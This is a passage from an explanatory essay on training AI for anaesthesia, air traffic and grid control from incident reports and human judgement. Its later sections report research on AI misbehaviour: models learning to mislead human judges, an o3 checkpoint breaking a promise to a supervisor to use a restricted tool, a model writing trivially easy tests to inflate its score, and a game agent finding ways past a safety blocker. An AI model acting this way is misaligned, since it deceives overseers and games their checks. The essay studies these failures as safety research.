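A database's purpose also affects its contents. Breathing and airway problems are the largest category in webAIRS. The Anesthesia Quality Institute created AIRS to detect rare and new dangers. Guffey reports that most AIRS cases concern equipment, hospital systems or drugs, and that airway problems make up a much smaller share. American patients probably do not have fewer airway problems. By 2023, clinicians had sent AIRS thousands of detailed reports and tens of thousands of cases of harm, so size alone does not remove this kind of difference.

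Reporting can make one kind of event look far more common than another when both happen equally often. Suppose a country has 1,000 drug mix-ups a year and 1,000 cases in which an anaesthetist fixes a badly fitting mask. Staff notice 90% of each, but they think half of the mix-ups they notice are worth reporting and only 5% of the mask problems. If they find time to report 40% of the events they think worth reporting, they will file 180 reports of mix-ups and 18 of mask problems.

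| | Drug mix-ups | Mask problems |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual incidents** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Chance of a report** | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18% | 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 1.8% |
| **Reports** | 180 | 18 |

The two problems are equally common, but mix-ups appear ten times as often in the database. Collecting reports for another ten years would not change the ratio. If an engineer trained a system on scenarios in these proportions, 91% of them would be mix-ups.

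Dividing the number of reports by the reporting rate gives the number of incidents, so 18 reports at a rate of 1.8% would mean 1,000 incidents. But reporting rates are hard to measure. The Bern result is compatible with any rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so 18 reports at that hospital's rate could represent anywhere from about 330 to 70,000 incidents. ANZCA therefore treats webAIRS as a way to find patterns, and warns that the number of reports does not show how common a problem is.

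### NASA's reporting system

Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff in the United States can report incidents to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the system had received 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023, including 106,087 that year. Two analysts, both experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They select some reports for full analysis and may phone those reporters to clarify details. They combine reports of the same event, add codes, remove everything that identifies the people involved and destroy the originals.

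People who think they broke an aviation rule have a strong incentive to report it. If they broke the rule by accident and send NASA a report within 10 days, the FAA will not fine them or suspend their licence, provided they meet certain other conditions. A controller who skilfully rescues a situation that someone else created has less to gain from reporting.

Fewer than 20% of submitted reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, so the selection also depends on what analysts consider important. NASA states on its search page, *ASRS Database Online*, that it does not verify or validate reports and cannot confirm their details.

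ASRS also forwards accident reports to the NTSB instead of processing them. This makes the database a poor guide to which recoveries work. Suppose pilots try one manoeuvre in 100 emergencies and avoid an accident in 95 of them, and try another in 100 similar emergencies and avoid an accident in 50. Even if every pilot who avoided an accident reported it, the database would contain 95 successes for the first manoeuvre, 50 for the second and no failures for either. A policy trained on these recoveries would learn that both are sound. Researchers would have to add the 55 accidents from the NTSB's files to see the difference.

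### Close encounters before the Washington collision

Reports and automatic measurements can differ greatly, even for one airport. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, by NTSB chair Homendy (2026), lists what each source had recorded around Washington National before the January 2025 collision.

| Source | What it counted | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| **Army pilots' reports** | Near collisions in the air | 0 |
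| **Airline pilots' reports** | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | 1.5 |
| **Radar data** | Airplanes within 500 feet of helicopters on two routes | 5.6 |
| **Collision-avoidance equipment** | Commands to pilots within 10 nautical miles of the airport | 15 |
| **Automatic risk detection** | Airplanes and helicopters within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | 390 |

The periods differ, and some run a few months past the collision. Under-reporting also doesn't explain the whole gap between 1.5 and 390, because pilots who keep apart by sight may legally fly that close. KBIA (2025), a public radio station, reports that the NTSB counted 15,214 encounters over 39 months, during which the airport handled 944,179 commercial flights. In 85 of the encounters, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Airline pilots also happened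 to file 85 reports, but over a different period.

Automatically collected data did not prevent the collision either. Between June 2022 and May 2025, the FAA's risk-detection software generated 874 reports on the area around the airport for staff to review, and the reviewers classified none as a near collision. Homendy found that they had largely checked whether anyone broke a rule, and an FAA manager acknowledged that two reviewers might judge the same encounter differently. An engineer who used those labels to pick out dangerous situations would have found none.

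Controllers in the tower understood the danger better. After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in almost the same place in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing the helicopter route along the river. They later asked for the danger areas to be marked as "hotspots" on pilots' charts, but the FAA refused because it uses that word for places on the ground. The controllers had identified the right place, but their managers did not act on it.

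### Reports from power grids

North American grid companies send accounts of disturbances to NERC under its event analysis programme, with a fuller analysis for the more serious ones. NERC publishes some of these as "lessons learned", short documents that leave out the company's name. Each describes a problem, such as control-room software that froze or a protective device with the wrong settings, and explains what happened, how the company corrected it and what others can learn.

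These documents help other companies fix equipment and procedures, but they are even less like demonstrations than an anaesthetist's report. They summarise an event for a whole company and seldom follow one dispatcher's decisions in sequence. The programme also selects events largely by their effects, such as the loss of equipment or customers. A dispatcher who reroutes power before a line overloads may therefore give the company nothing to report, much like the anaesthetist in Bern whose complex case involved no mistake.

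### Scenarios, requests for help and mistakes

An incomplete report can still be useful in a simulator. An instructor needs to know how the emergency began and what made it difficult, and a narrative often contains both. The simulator then generates the readings and records what a new person does, with exact times. As the staged anaesthesia crises showed, that performance may not be worth copying. Reports are especially helpful for finding emergencies an instructor would not have invented. Soon after AIRS began in 2011, for instance, clinicians reported air entering patients' bloodstreams during an endoscopic procedure on the bile ducts. Guffey says doctors now commonly use carbon dioxide for this procedure to reduce the risk.

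Guffey also thinks the problem may have become rarer, because few reports have followed. But clinicians might have stopped reporting it once it was no longer new.

After the Washington collision, the NTSB called for training built around realistic scenarios. Its report, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, recommends new lessons on visual separation, which controllers would repeat in annual simulator sessions. Investigators also simulated the collision with newer collision-avoidance software on the airliner, modified to give commands down to 300 feet. According to Homendy, this cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. Engineers could test a policy trained by imitation the same way, by starting it in the situation from a report and changing the details on each run.

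Reports can also help engineers decide when a system should stop and ask its mentor. Distance alone would be a poor trigger, because a system that asked whenever a helicopter and an airplane near Washington came within 1 nautical mile laterally and 400 feet vertically would have asked about 13 times a day. Controllers there already heard frequent conflict alerts, which sounded during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions in the half hour before the collision. Estimates cited by Homendy suggest that 81–87% of such alerts are a nuisance, and frequent false alarms can make people slower to respond to real ones.

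The close-call reports would have allowed a narrower trigger for requesting human help. They mentioned airplanes approaching runway 33, helicopters above their recommended altitude and one controller handling both kinds of traffic. A system could request help when several of these occurred together. Some situations are too dangerous even with help. A helicopter correctly following the route at its maximum altitude over the eastern shore could pass only about 75 feet below an airliner landing on runway 33. The NTSB urged the FAA to ban helicopters from that part of the route during such landings.

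Mistakes in reports are harder to use. Behavioural cloning would copy them, so engineers have to label them as actions to avoid. But a mistake rules out only one action. If a controller has 20 possible headings and one leads to a near miss, 19 remain, and some may be worse. Whether an action is a mistake also depends on the circumstances. Approving a pilot's request for visual separation had worked many times at Washington National. Training a system never to approve it would make the system overcautious on a clear day with two aircraft. But the system couldn't learn when to refuse from a label that records only that approval once went wrong.

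Examples from near-miss reports are safer to use in tests than in training. Engineers can recreate the situation in a simulator and check whether the policy repeats the mistake, which would reveal a fault. If the policy does something else, experts still have to judge that action.

### Matching recoveries to recordings

On 1 May 2025, three months after the collision, an army helicopter climbed unexpectedly near the same airport as a Republic Airways flight approached. The controller told the airliner to break off its landing and go around. According to Fox 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport*, the two came within 0.4 miles horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Here a competent person met a dangerous situation and ended it, which is exactly what ordinary logs rarely contain. To make a demonstration from such an event, researchers could:

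1. Find its time and place from a report or an automatic alert.
2. Collect the radar and radio recordings and line up their clocks.
3. Ask the controller what revealed the danger and what other responses seemed possible.
4. Have independent experts judge the recovery, and remove any earlier mistakes that helped cause the danger.

A demonstration made from a near-miss report would be safe to produce, and it would start in a situation that DAgger could reach only by letting a partly trained policy make a mistake.

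Researchers would have to decide how far back to begin each recording. Homendy summarises a 2007 study by Allendoerfer and colleagues, who examined how controllers at 22 air traffic facilities responded to 607 conflict alerts. In airport areas, 44% of the alerts got no response. In 67% of the cases where controllers did act, they acted before the alert sounded. A recording that began with the alert would therefore miss most of the actions worth copying, and might teach a system that conflicts resolve themselves.

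The radio recordings also need to come from both the tower and the aircraft. Two minutes before the Washington collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that the airliner was "circling" to runway 33, but the helicopter's recorder did not pick up that word. Later, the controller told the crew to pass behind the airliner, but a 0.8-second press of a microphone button in the helicopter blocked part of the instruction. The crew seem to ignore a clear instruction if only the tower's recording is used, and a policy trained on that recording would not learn to check that a message got through.

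Near misses would be easy to find by looking for commands from collision-avoidance equipment, because ground receivers log them automatically. But when pilots follow a command, the recovery demonstrates the equipment's written policy. The human decisions worth recording are those the controller made beforehand and those the pilots made when the equipment gave no command.

Routine logs can also record the reasons for a decision. Until the Washington tower dropped the requirement in 2023, supervisors had to log when and why they combined the helicopter and airliner positions. A supervisor combined them on the night of the collision. Homendy concludes that dropping the requirement made supervisors less likely to weigh the risks, and the NTSB wants every tower to keep such a log. These logs would also give engineers demonstrations of a decision that radar cannot show.

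The greatest obstacle is that people report more freely when they are anonymous, but matching a report to a radar recording requires the exact time and place of the event. NASA's analysts remove the time stamp from each report and destroy the original, so later researchers cannot make the match. NASA could match the two first and then remove the names, but anyone who had collected the flight's public position signals could still identify it from a radar track near a known airport. The recordings also may not last. The NTSB has asked the FAA to notify everyone involved in a near collision while the data still exist, after finding that helicopter operators were largely unaware of their part in these events.

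Hospitals may find this easier, because a monitor recording without a date or name reveals less. Colleagues in a small department could still recognise an unusual case, so access would need to be limited. The Bern study also suggests a way to avoid depending on voluntary reports. Its researchers searched for incidents and found 101 in two months, and every staff member they approached agreed to an interview. At that rate, one large department could find about 600 critical airway incidents a year. If researchers linked each incident to its monitor recording and interviewed the anaesthetist within a day or two, they could collect real recoveries, along with the anaesthetists' reasons for what they did, much faster than by waiting for reports. Most would involve ordinary difficulties, and complete airway failures would still be very rare.

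## What can be done where people can only judge the result?

Logs, exercises and near-miss reports cannot provide demonstrations of a task that nobody can do. Some tasks are too fast for people, such as switching equipment within seconds to hold a grid's voltage. Others involve too many options. If each of 20 substations has ten possible layouts, a dispatcher faces 10²⁰ combinations and can easily check one for overloads, but cannot find the best one by hand. Conditions may also be so new that nobody has experience of them. Some results arrive so late that nobody can tell at the time who is doing well, as with kidney injury that appears days after surgery.

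People may still recognise a good result in all these cases, and engineers can train a system on their judgements. But a judgement may come too late to prevent harm, or may reward a result that only looks good.

### Learning from comparisons

The 2017 method behind the simulated backflip uses two neural networks. One is the policy, and the other predicts how much reward a person would give each moment of the policy's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side:

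1. The policy acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
2. A person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. Training adjusts the reward network to fit all the comparisons so far.

To link rewards to choices, the method adds up the predicted reward over each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, it assumes that a person will prefer clip 1 with probability

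exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 3 and 2, the person should prefer clip 1 about 73% of the time. The log loss is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if the person picks clip 2, so a surprising choice changes the network more. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability at 95%, so one careless answer has less effect on the network.

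For the backflip, the researchers made 900 comparisons themselves, and the simulated robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat.

Two of the paper's less successful experiments are more relevant to dangerous work. In one, a program stood in for the human judge and compared clips only at the start of training. The resulting policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. Judges therefore have to keep watching as the policy changes, so the policy has to keep acting. In the other, the method failed to get past the first level of the game Qbert with human judges, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Short clips of a power grid or an operation could be just as hard to judge, since a dangerous decision may look harmless for an hour.

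By 2026 this approach had become one of several standard ways to train language models. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes methods that replace the human judge with another AI, and methods that reward answers a program can check, such as a mathematical result or working code. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), reward networks trained on preferences apply widely but can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but need a checkable result. For tasks without one, developers increasingly use rubrics, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as lists of explicit criteria that a language model scores one by one. Rubrics still have the problem seen in Pong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work showing that a rubric written in advance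 can miss failures that emerge as the model changes during training.

Much of the work in running a power grid or controlling air traffic has results that a program can check, such as line loadings or the distance between aircraft. Less of an anaesthetist's work can be checked this way, because a steady blood pressure is only part of what a patient needs.

### Before, during and after

A person can judge a proposal before the system carries it out, stop an action under way, or score the result afterwards.

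| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the person judges** | A plan and its forecast effects | The action as it unfolds | What happened |
| **Can it prevent an irreversible error?** | Yes, if the person spots it | Yes, if the person is quick enough | No, only a repeat |
| **Main weakness** | The forecast may be wrong | People react slowly | The harm comes first |

Dispatchers already use the first kind of judgement when they submit planned actions to a regional coordinator. The person checking needs enough time and a believable forecast, but doesn't need to be able to come up with the plan. Nobody could approve each switching action in an event like the last seconds of the Iberian blackout, so people would have to approve a written rule or a trained policy in advance.

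Having people judge behaviour beforehand can also replace some of the trial and error in training. In DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, users rate imagined behaviour before the system has tried it. The resulting reward network could detect unsafe states that the system had never visited. However, the experiments used only simulated users, on a navigation task and a racing game. The deployed system also needs a reliable model of what its actions will do.

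When results arrive late, a mistake can be repeated many times before anyone detects it. If a hospital performs 30 operations a day and doctors measure kidney injury three days after each one, a new dosing policy that causes such injury will be used on about 90 patients before the first result arrives. Off-policy evaluation, which estimates the policy's effects from old records, avoids exposing patients to the new doses but gives little evidence about doses that anaesthetists rarely used.

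### Low-stakes decisions

Judging decisions after the fact is good enough when no small group of them matters much. Paul Christiano calls such situations low-stakes in *Low stakes alignment*. In these situations, people care only about average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If conditions change, the system may perform badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses become serious.

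Christiano makes this precise by comparing the system with one that always does what people want. Let m be the most that one decision can cost, k the delay before training catches up, counted in decisions, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is a total shortfall of no more than roughly

m × k × √T

Suppose a bad energy purchase costs at most €100 and retraining lags 100 purchases behind. Ignoring a constant factor, the allowed shortfall averages €100 a purchase over the first 10,000 purchases, so the system could make the worst choice every time and stay within the limit. Over a million purchases, the average falls to €10. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for simple training problems. For neural networks, Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect something similar.

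Routine purchases by the Swissgrid Optimizer come close to this case, since operators supervise it and can measure each result soon afterwards. A decision that could start a national blackout does not, because m is then so large that the formula permits the blackout it should exclude. The same action can fall into either category depending on the safeguards. A small change in an infusion is low-stakes while an anaesthetist is watching and a dose limit is in force, but much less so without them.

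Christiano warns that a situation could also deteriorate in a thousand small steps, none of which people understand. For example, a system might cut a power grid's reserves slightly every week, saving money each time and causing no trouble for years. People scoring each week's result would reward every cut until a large power station failed. Someone therefore has to review the total change as well as the individual decisions.

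### Stopping an action under way

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a person could prevent every catastrophe while a system learned by reinforcement. It treated one outcome as catastrophic in each of three video games: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defences in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner.

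A person watched a system play a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the system was about to cause a catastrophe, the person replaced its action with a safe one, and the system received a penalty. A second network, the Blocker, then learned to copy the person's decisions and supervised the rest of the training at full speed.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the systems learned to play well without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but did not stop.

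In Road Runner, the system could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level. An earlier Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the system found another, which was to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

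The Blocker is trained by imitation learning, so it can fail in situations its training records do not cover. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because training will reinforce an action that gets past the Blocker and earns more reward.

Penalties without blocking did not work either. In all three games, systems that were heavily penalized for catastrophes kept causing them at a low rate. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Once the system had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it stopped receiving the penalty, and its probability of entering the zone drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. The blocking therefore has to stay in place after training.

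The cost in human time is

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, the human time was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The 166 was low because an untrained system attempts catastrophes often, and it rose to about 100,000 once the system had learned to avoid them. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a more complex game, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year of watching.

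Suppose a system that adjusts infusions proposes a dangerous dose once in 100,000 minutes. Collecting 120 examples would take 12 million minutes, or about 67,000 three-hour operations. An anaesthetist is already in the room, so the extra wages might be small. But the anaesthetist would have to stay ready for a dangerous proposal that comes about once in 556 operations, and Cai and colleagues doubted that anaesthetists can concentrate even for hours.

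Saunders and colleagues also chose only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent. But in ordinary Pong, the mistake that loses a point may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost. A supervisor who began watching the Iberian blackout when the generators disconnected would have been in a similar position, because the voltage had already risen and many reactors were still unconnected.

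Human intervention remains common in robot learning. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reports that existing systems generally leave the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to take over and supply the correction. Its method transfers much of this work to a second learning system but keeps human takeover as a backup. The paper also describes RLIF, which treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the correction itself need not be nearly perfect. RLIF suits tasks where people can see that something is going wrong but cannot show the best response.

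### The rule of three

Whichever method engineers use, they eventually have to show that the system rarely fails. The formula for emergencies missing from a data set applies here too. If the system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is about exp(−np), which equals 5% when np is about 3. After n clean trials, therefore, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below

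3 / n

By this rule, known as the rule of three, a bound of 1 in 100,000 requires 300,000 clean trials. A hospital that performs 10,000 operations a year would need 30 years to complete them. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 474,000. If the judges notice only half of all failures, it takes 600,000 trials with no noticed failures to support the same bound. Retraining the system changes the policy, so strictly the count starts again.

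The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Even then, a system with a low overall failure rate can have a high one in emergencies. At the rate that Siddiqui and colleagues cite, 300,000 operations on children would include about 42 cardiac arrests. If the system handled all 42 correctly, its failure rate during arrests could still be about 7%.

Simulators make large numbers of tests practical. Project Bluebird's digital twin, running 50 times faster than real time, could complete 300,000 half-hour exercises for one sector in 125 days. These would bound the failure rate in the twin, with its simulated aircraft and chosen traffic. The rule does not account for differences between the twin and real airspace, so engineers have to justify those separately.

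### Pleasing the judge

Suppose engineers reward a grid-control system for every five-minute snapshot in which no line is overloaded. A policy that allows overloads only between snapshots gets the maximum reward. Engineers who notice this can fix it by measuring more often. When the judge is a person, the equivalent flaw is harder to find, because training can lead the policy to exploit whatever that person tends to overlook.

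Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with language models trained on human preferences. They gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. Training made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for reading questions and 18.3% for programming. Nobody intended this effect, which arose because convincing errors received more reward than obvious ones.

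A deeper worry is that a system might learn to track what its judge rewards, whatever that is. As long as the judge rewards the right behaviour, such a system acts exactly like one that has learned the intended task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate the two:

1. Make two copies of a language model.
2. Train one copy on invented articles and memos according to which the grader, the program that scores the model in training, rewards one behaviour while the developers want the opposite.
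3. Train the other copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

The researchers call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference in both copies. They tested several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The tendency to follow the grader generally grew as reinforcement learning went on.

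In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish the job without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| **Early in training** | 40% | 24% |
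| **Late in training** | 87% | 9% |

The late version looks more honest than the early one when the documents describe a grader that rewards honesty, but far less honest when they describe one that rewards finishing. A safety test using the first kind of grader would therefore have ranked the two versions in the wrong order.

More training against bad behaviour may not help. Højmark and colleagues point out that it might only change what the model has learned about which behaviour earns reward in which setting. The rule of three is also less useful if behaviour depends on the setting, since 300,000 clean trials under observation would not show what happens when nobody is grading. The experiments used a language model working mainly on code, whereas a small network that sets infusion rates has no obvious way to represent its grader. The danger is greater for a general-purpose model that reads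 the control room's procedures and writes plans for dispatchers to approve.

### Sound method or good results

Engineers can combine a result-based reward, which gives one score at the end, with a method-based reward, which scores the steps. They can also check every tenth or hundredth step, which *The Critical Horizon* (2026) calls partial supervision.

The main argument for judging method is that results can be late, missing or easy to game. *The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organisation that built AI tools for reasoning, gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Good results can also come from luck. Project Bluebird's agents always kept aircraft the required distance apart, but instructors still found their methods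 unsafe.

This argument is stronger when disasters are rare. If a shortcut saves time but causes an accident once in 100,000 uses, a reward based on results will favour it in nearly all its other uses. An experienced judge can object to the shortcut the first time it appears.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned judgement of method into a training rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that maximise

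reward now + rewards from later steps

MONA replaces the second part:

reward now + approval

Approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be, and it must not depend on what happens afterwards. An anaesthetist would approve a dose because it suited the patient's condition, even if the patient's blood pressure later fell for another reason. The system then has no incentive to set up a long plan that the overseer does not understand.

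In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary training led the model to write tests so simple that almost any program could pass. The measured score rose, but the programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Training with MONA produced better programs, despite a lower measured score.

People can also misjudge a system's methods. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that a system trained this way will gradually produce more persuasive explanations, and eventually false ones where the judge can't check them. It also predicts that advanced systems would lose much of their ability, because each step only has to look good, even if it doesn't help finish the project. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA cannot stop a system from fooling the overseer with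 a single action, and they do not recommend it for today's systems.

Replacing the human judge with a trained network doesn't remove the problem. According to *VeriGate* (2026), networks that score individual steps can be biased and gamed, while rewards based on results are hard to game if the check is trustworthy.

Experiments support both sides. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data-analysis model trained on scores for each step outperformed one trained only on results, whose reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps. But *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that rewarding only a correct final verdict can also teach a model to locate the first wrong step in a solution. The gains were smaller on agent tasks, where a failure may come from something the agent never did. A control-room dispatcher who fails to act likewise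 leaves no faulty step to mark.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) offers a sensible rule, which is to reward results when a reliable and complete measure of them exists and to reward method otherwise. Grid balancing nearly has such a measure. Distance between aircraft is a reliable measure but an incomplete one, because it doesn't show how narrowly a plan avoided trouble. Engineers can make it more complete by testing each plan with late pilots and failed radios, as Mallard's designers did, which turns part of the instructors' judgement of method into a measurable result.

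### Finding what the teachers missed

People who judge an AI's method by human standards may reject a method better than their own. When the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, the move baffled top players and at first looked like a blunder. After the game, they understood that it was brilliant. An expert who had to approve each move in advance might well have rejected it.

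A system trained on results can find such moves because it doesn't have to imitate people. Ought notes that a later program, MuZero, reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without using human games. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models. Its developers rewarded correct final answers without first training the model on human solutions, because copying people might have kept it from discovering new strategies.

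People's judgements can also train a system better than a raw score does. In a driving game that Christiano and colleagues tested, the official reward came from overtaking other cars, which a beginner rarely managed by chance. Human judges gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the system trained on their choices did better than one trained by a comparable method on the official score.

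Games are an unusually favourable case, however. The rules define winning exactly, and a loss hurts nobody, so a program can lose millions of times while it learns. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the reward may be wrong, people can't always tell whether a strategy nobody understands is a discovery or the result of a scoring error.

On a grid, engineers could let a system search freely in a simulator and give dispatchers time to study what it finds. They could test an odd-looking layout against faults the search did not consider, and ask why it works. This would be slower than letting the system act, and dispatchers would probably discard some good solutions. But they could use the layouts they came to understand themselves, and their logs would then contain demonstrations of something no dispatcher had known how to do before.

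## What may a safety argument based on demonstrations assume?

A safety argument is a reasoned case that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with its assumptions stated so that others can check them. A system can search freely for unusual solutions in a simulator, where a blackout harms nobody. On a live grid, it cannot test whether an action causes a blackout by trying it, so anyone making the safety argument has to explain how else the system could predict the result.

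*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner has no way to tell which is which. A wrong guess is permanent, so the learner cannot use trial and error. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any mistake, for example because someone returns it to the start after each attempt. Without that assumption, people have to tell the learner in advance which actions are disastrous or let it ask.

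### Asking about unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, built a mathematical model of asking. A machine makes T decisions one after another. Each time, it observes the situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of a decision is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore the product of all the payoffs:

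μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Multiplying the probabilities that each decision is safe shows how small risks accumulate, while averaging them does not. If each of a million decisions is 99.9999% safe, the average is also 99.9999%, but the chance that all of them are safe is only about 37%.

The machine never observes its payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The aim is for total regret to shrink towards zero as T grows, and for the machine to ask about a shrinking share of its decisions.

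In general, any method that asks the mentor about an ever smaller share of decisions has a worst-case regret that approaches 1, meaning the machine is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. A coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each section, so an answer about one gives no clue about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, the machine asks about 1,000 of them, and a wrong action never adds more than a 1 in 20,000 risk. The machine has to guess in the other 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half. Over a million decisions, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1 in 50,000.

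Real expertise is less arbitrary than coin tosses. Plaut and colleagues proved that the machine can succeed if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and answers carry over between similar situations. The 2025 version of their method works like this:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The machine looks through the unfamiliar situations it has already asked about and finds the nearest one in which the mentor chose that same action.
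3. If that situation is close enough, the machine acts.
4. If not, it asks, does what the mentor would do and adds the answer to its list.

The machine also makes occasional random queries so that the learning algorithm keeps improving. The algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the danger of each one.

A machine that only avoids catastrophe may still do its job badly, so the 2025 paper extended the result to any reward, in settings with irreversible actions and no resets. It splits the machine's shortfall into two parts. The machine may get into worse situations than the mentor would, and it may act worse than the mentor in the situations it reaches. The first part resembles the compounding errors of behavioural cloning. The proof shows that any method guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier model also keeps both parts small.

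### How often the machine would have to ask

The bounds on the number of questions and on the total shortfall in reward both grow in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. The table works this out for a million decisions, ignoring constants.

| Measurements | Exponent | Questions | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3/4 | 32,000 | 3% |
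| **2** | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10% |
| **10** | 21/22 | 530,000 | 53% |
| **19** | 39/40 | 710,000 | 71% |

The share falls very slowly as decisions accumulate. With ten measurements, it would reach 10% only after 10²² decisions, which would take over 300 trillion years at one decision per second. The propofol system that Cai and colleagues trained on brain operations has 19 inputs.

The constants make this worse. One is the width of the range of situations raised to the power n, which can reach 100,000 for ten measurements that each run from 0 to 1. The bound then exceeds the number of decisions, so it guarantees nothing. Real measurements are often correlated, as successive blood pressure readings are, so a real task may need far fewer questions than the bound allows.

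The theorem therefore shows that this kind of safe learning is possible, but engineers cannot use it to calculate how safe a particular system is. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with existing data could improve the bounds significantly, because the machine would no longer need to ask about every kind of situation. Operator logs could provide this data for routine work.

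### Pessimists, advisers and abstainers

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes different assumptions. It describes an agent that considers many possible models of the world and weights each by how well it fits past experience. The agent keeps just enough of the most likely models to cover a set share of its belief, say 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

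Suppose an agent has three models of how a patient responds to a drug:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Weighted average | Worst of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight** | 70% | 26% | 4% | – | – |
| **Value of a new dose** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.2 |
| **Value of the usual dose** | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.6 |

An agent that relied on the average would narrowly prefer the new dose. The pessimistic agent considers only models A and B, which together cover 96% of the probability, and chooses the usual dose. Alone, it would never try anything new, so it hands control to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

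Cohen and Hutter proved that a kind of pessimistic agent that can ask a mentor for help eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while asking less and less often. If it is pessimistic enough, it will also probably never be the first to cause an event of a given kind, even one its designers did not think to forbid. The proof assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers, and the calculations are too large for any real computer.

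*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) assumes less about the mentor, whom it calls an advisor. The advisor must never take an action that does lasting damage, but needs only a small chance of taking the best action. The machine considers a list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor, and acts alone only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. It can therefore outperform the advisor by combining the best of the advisor's safe choices.

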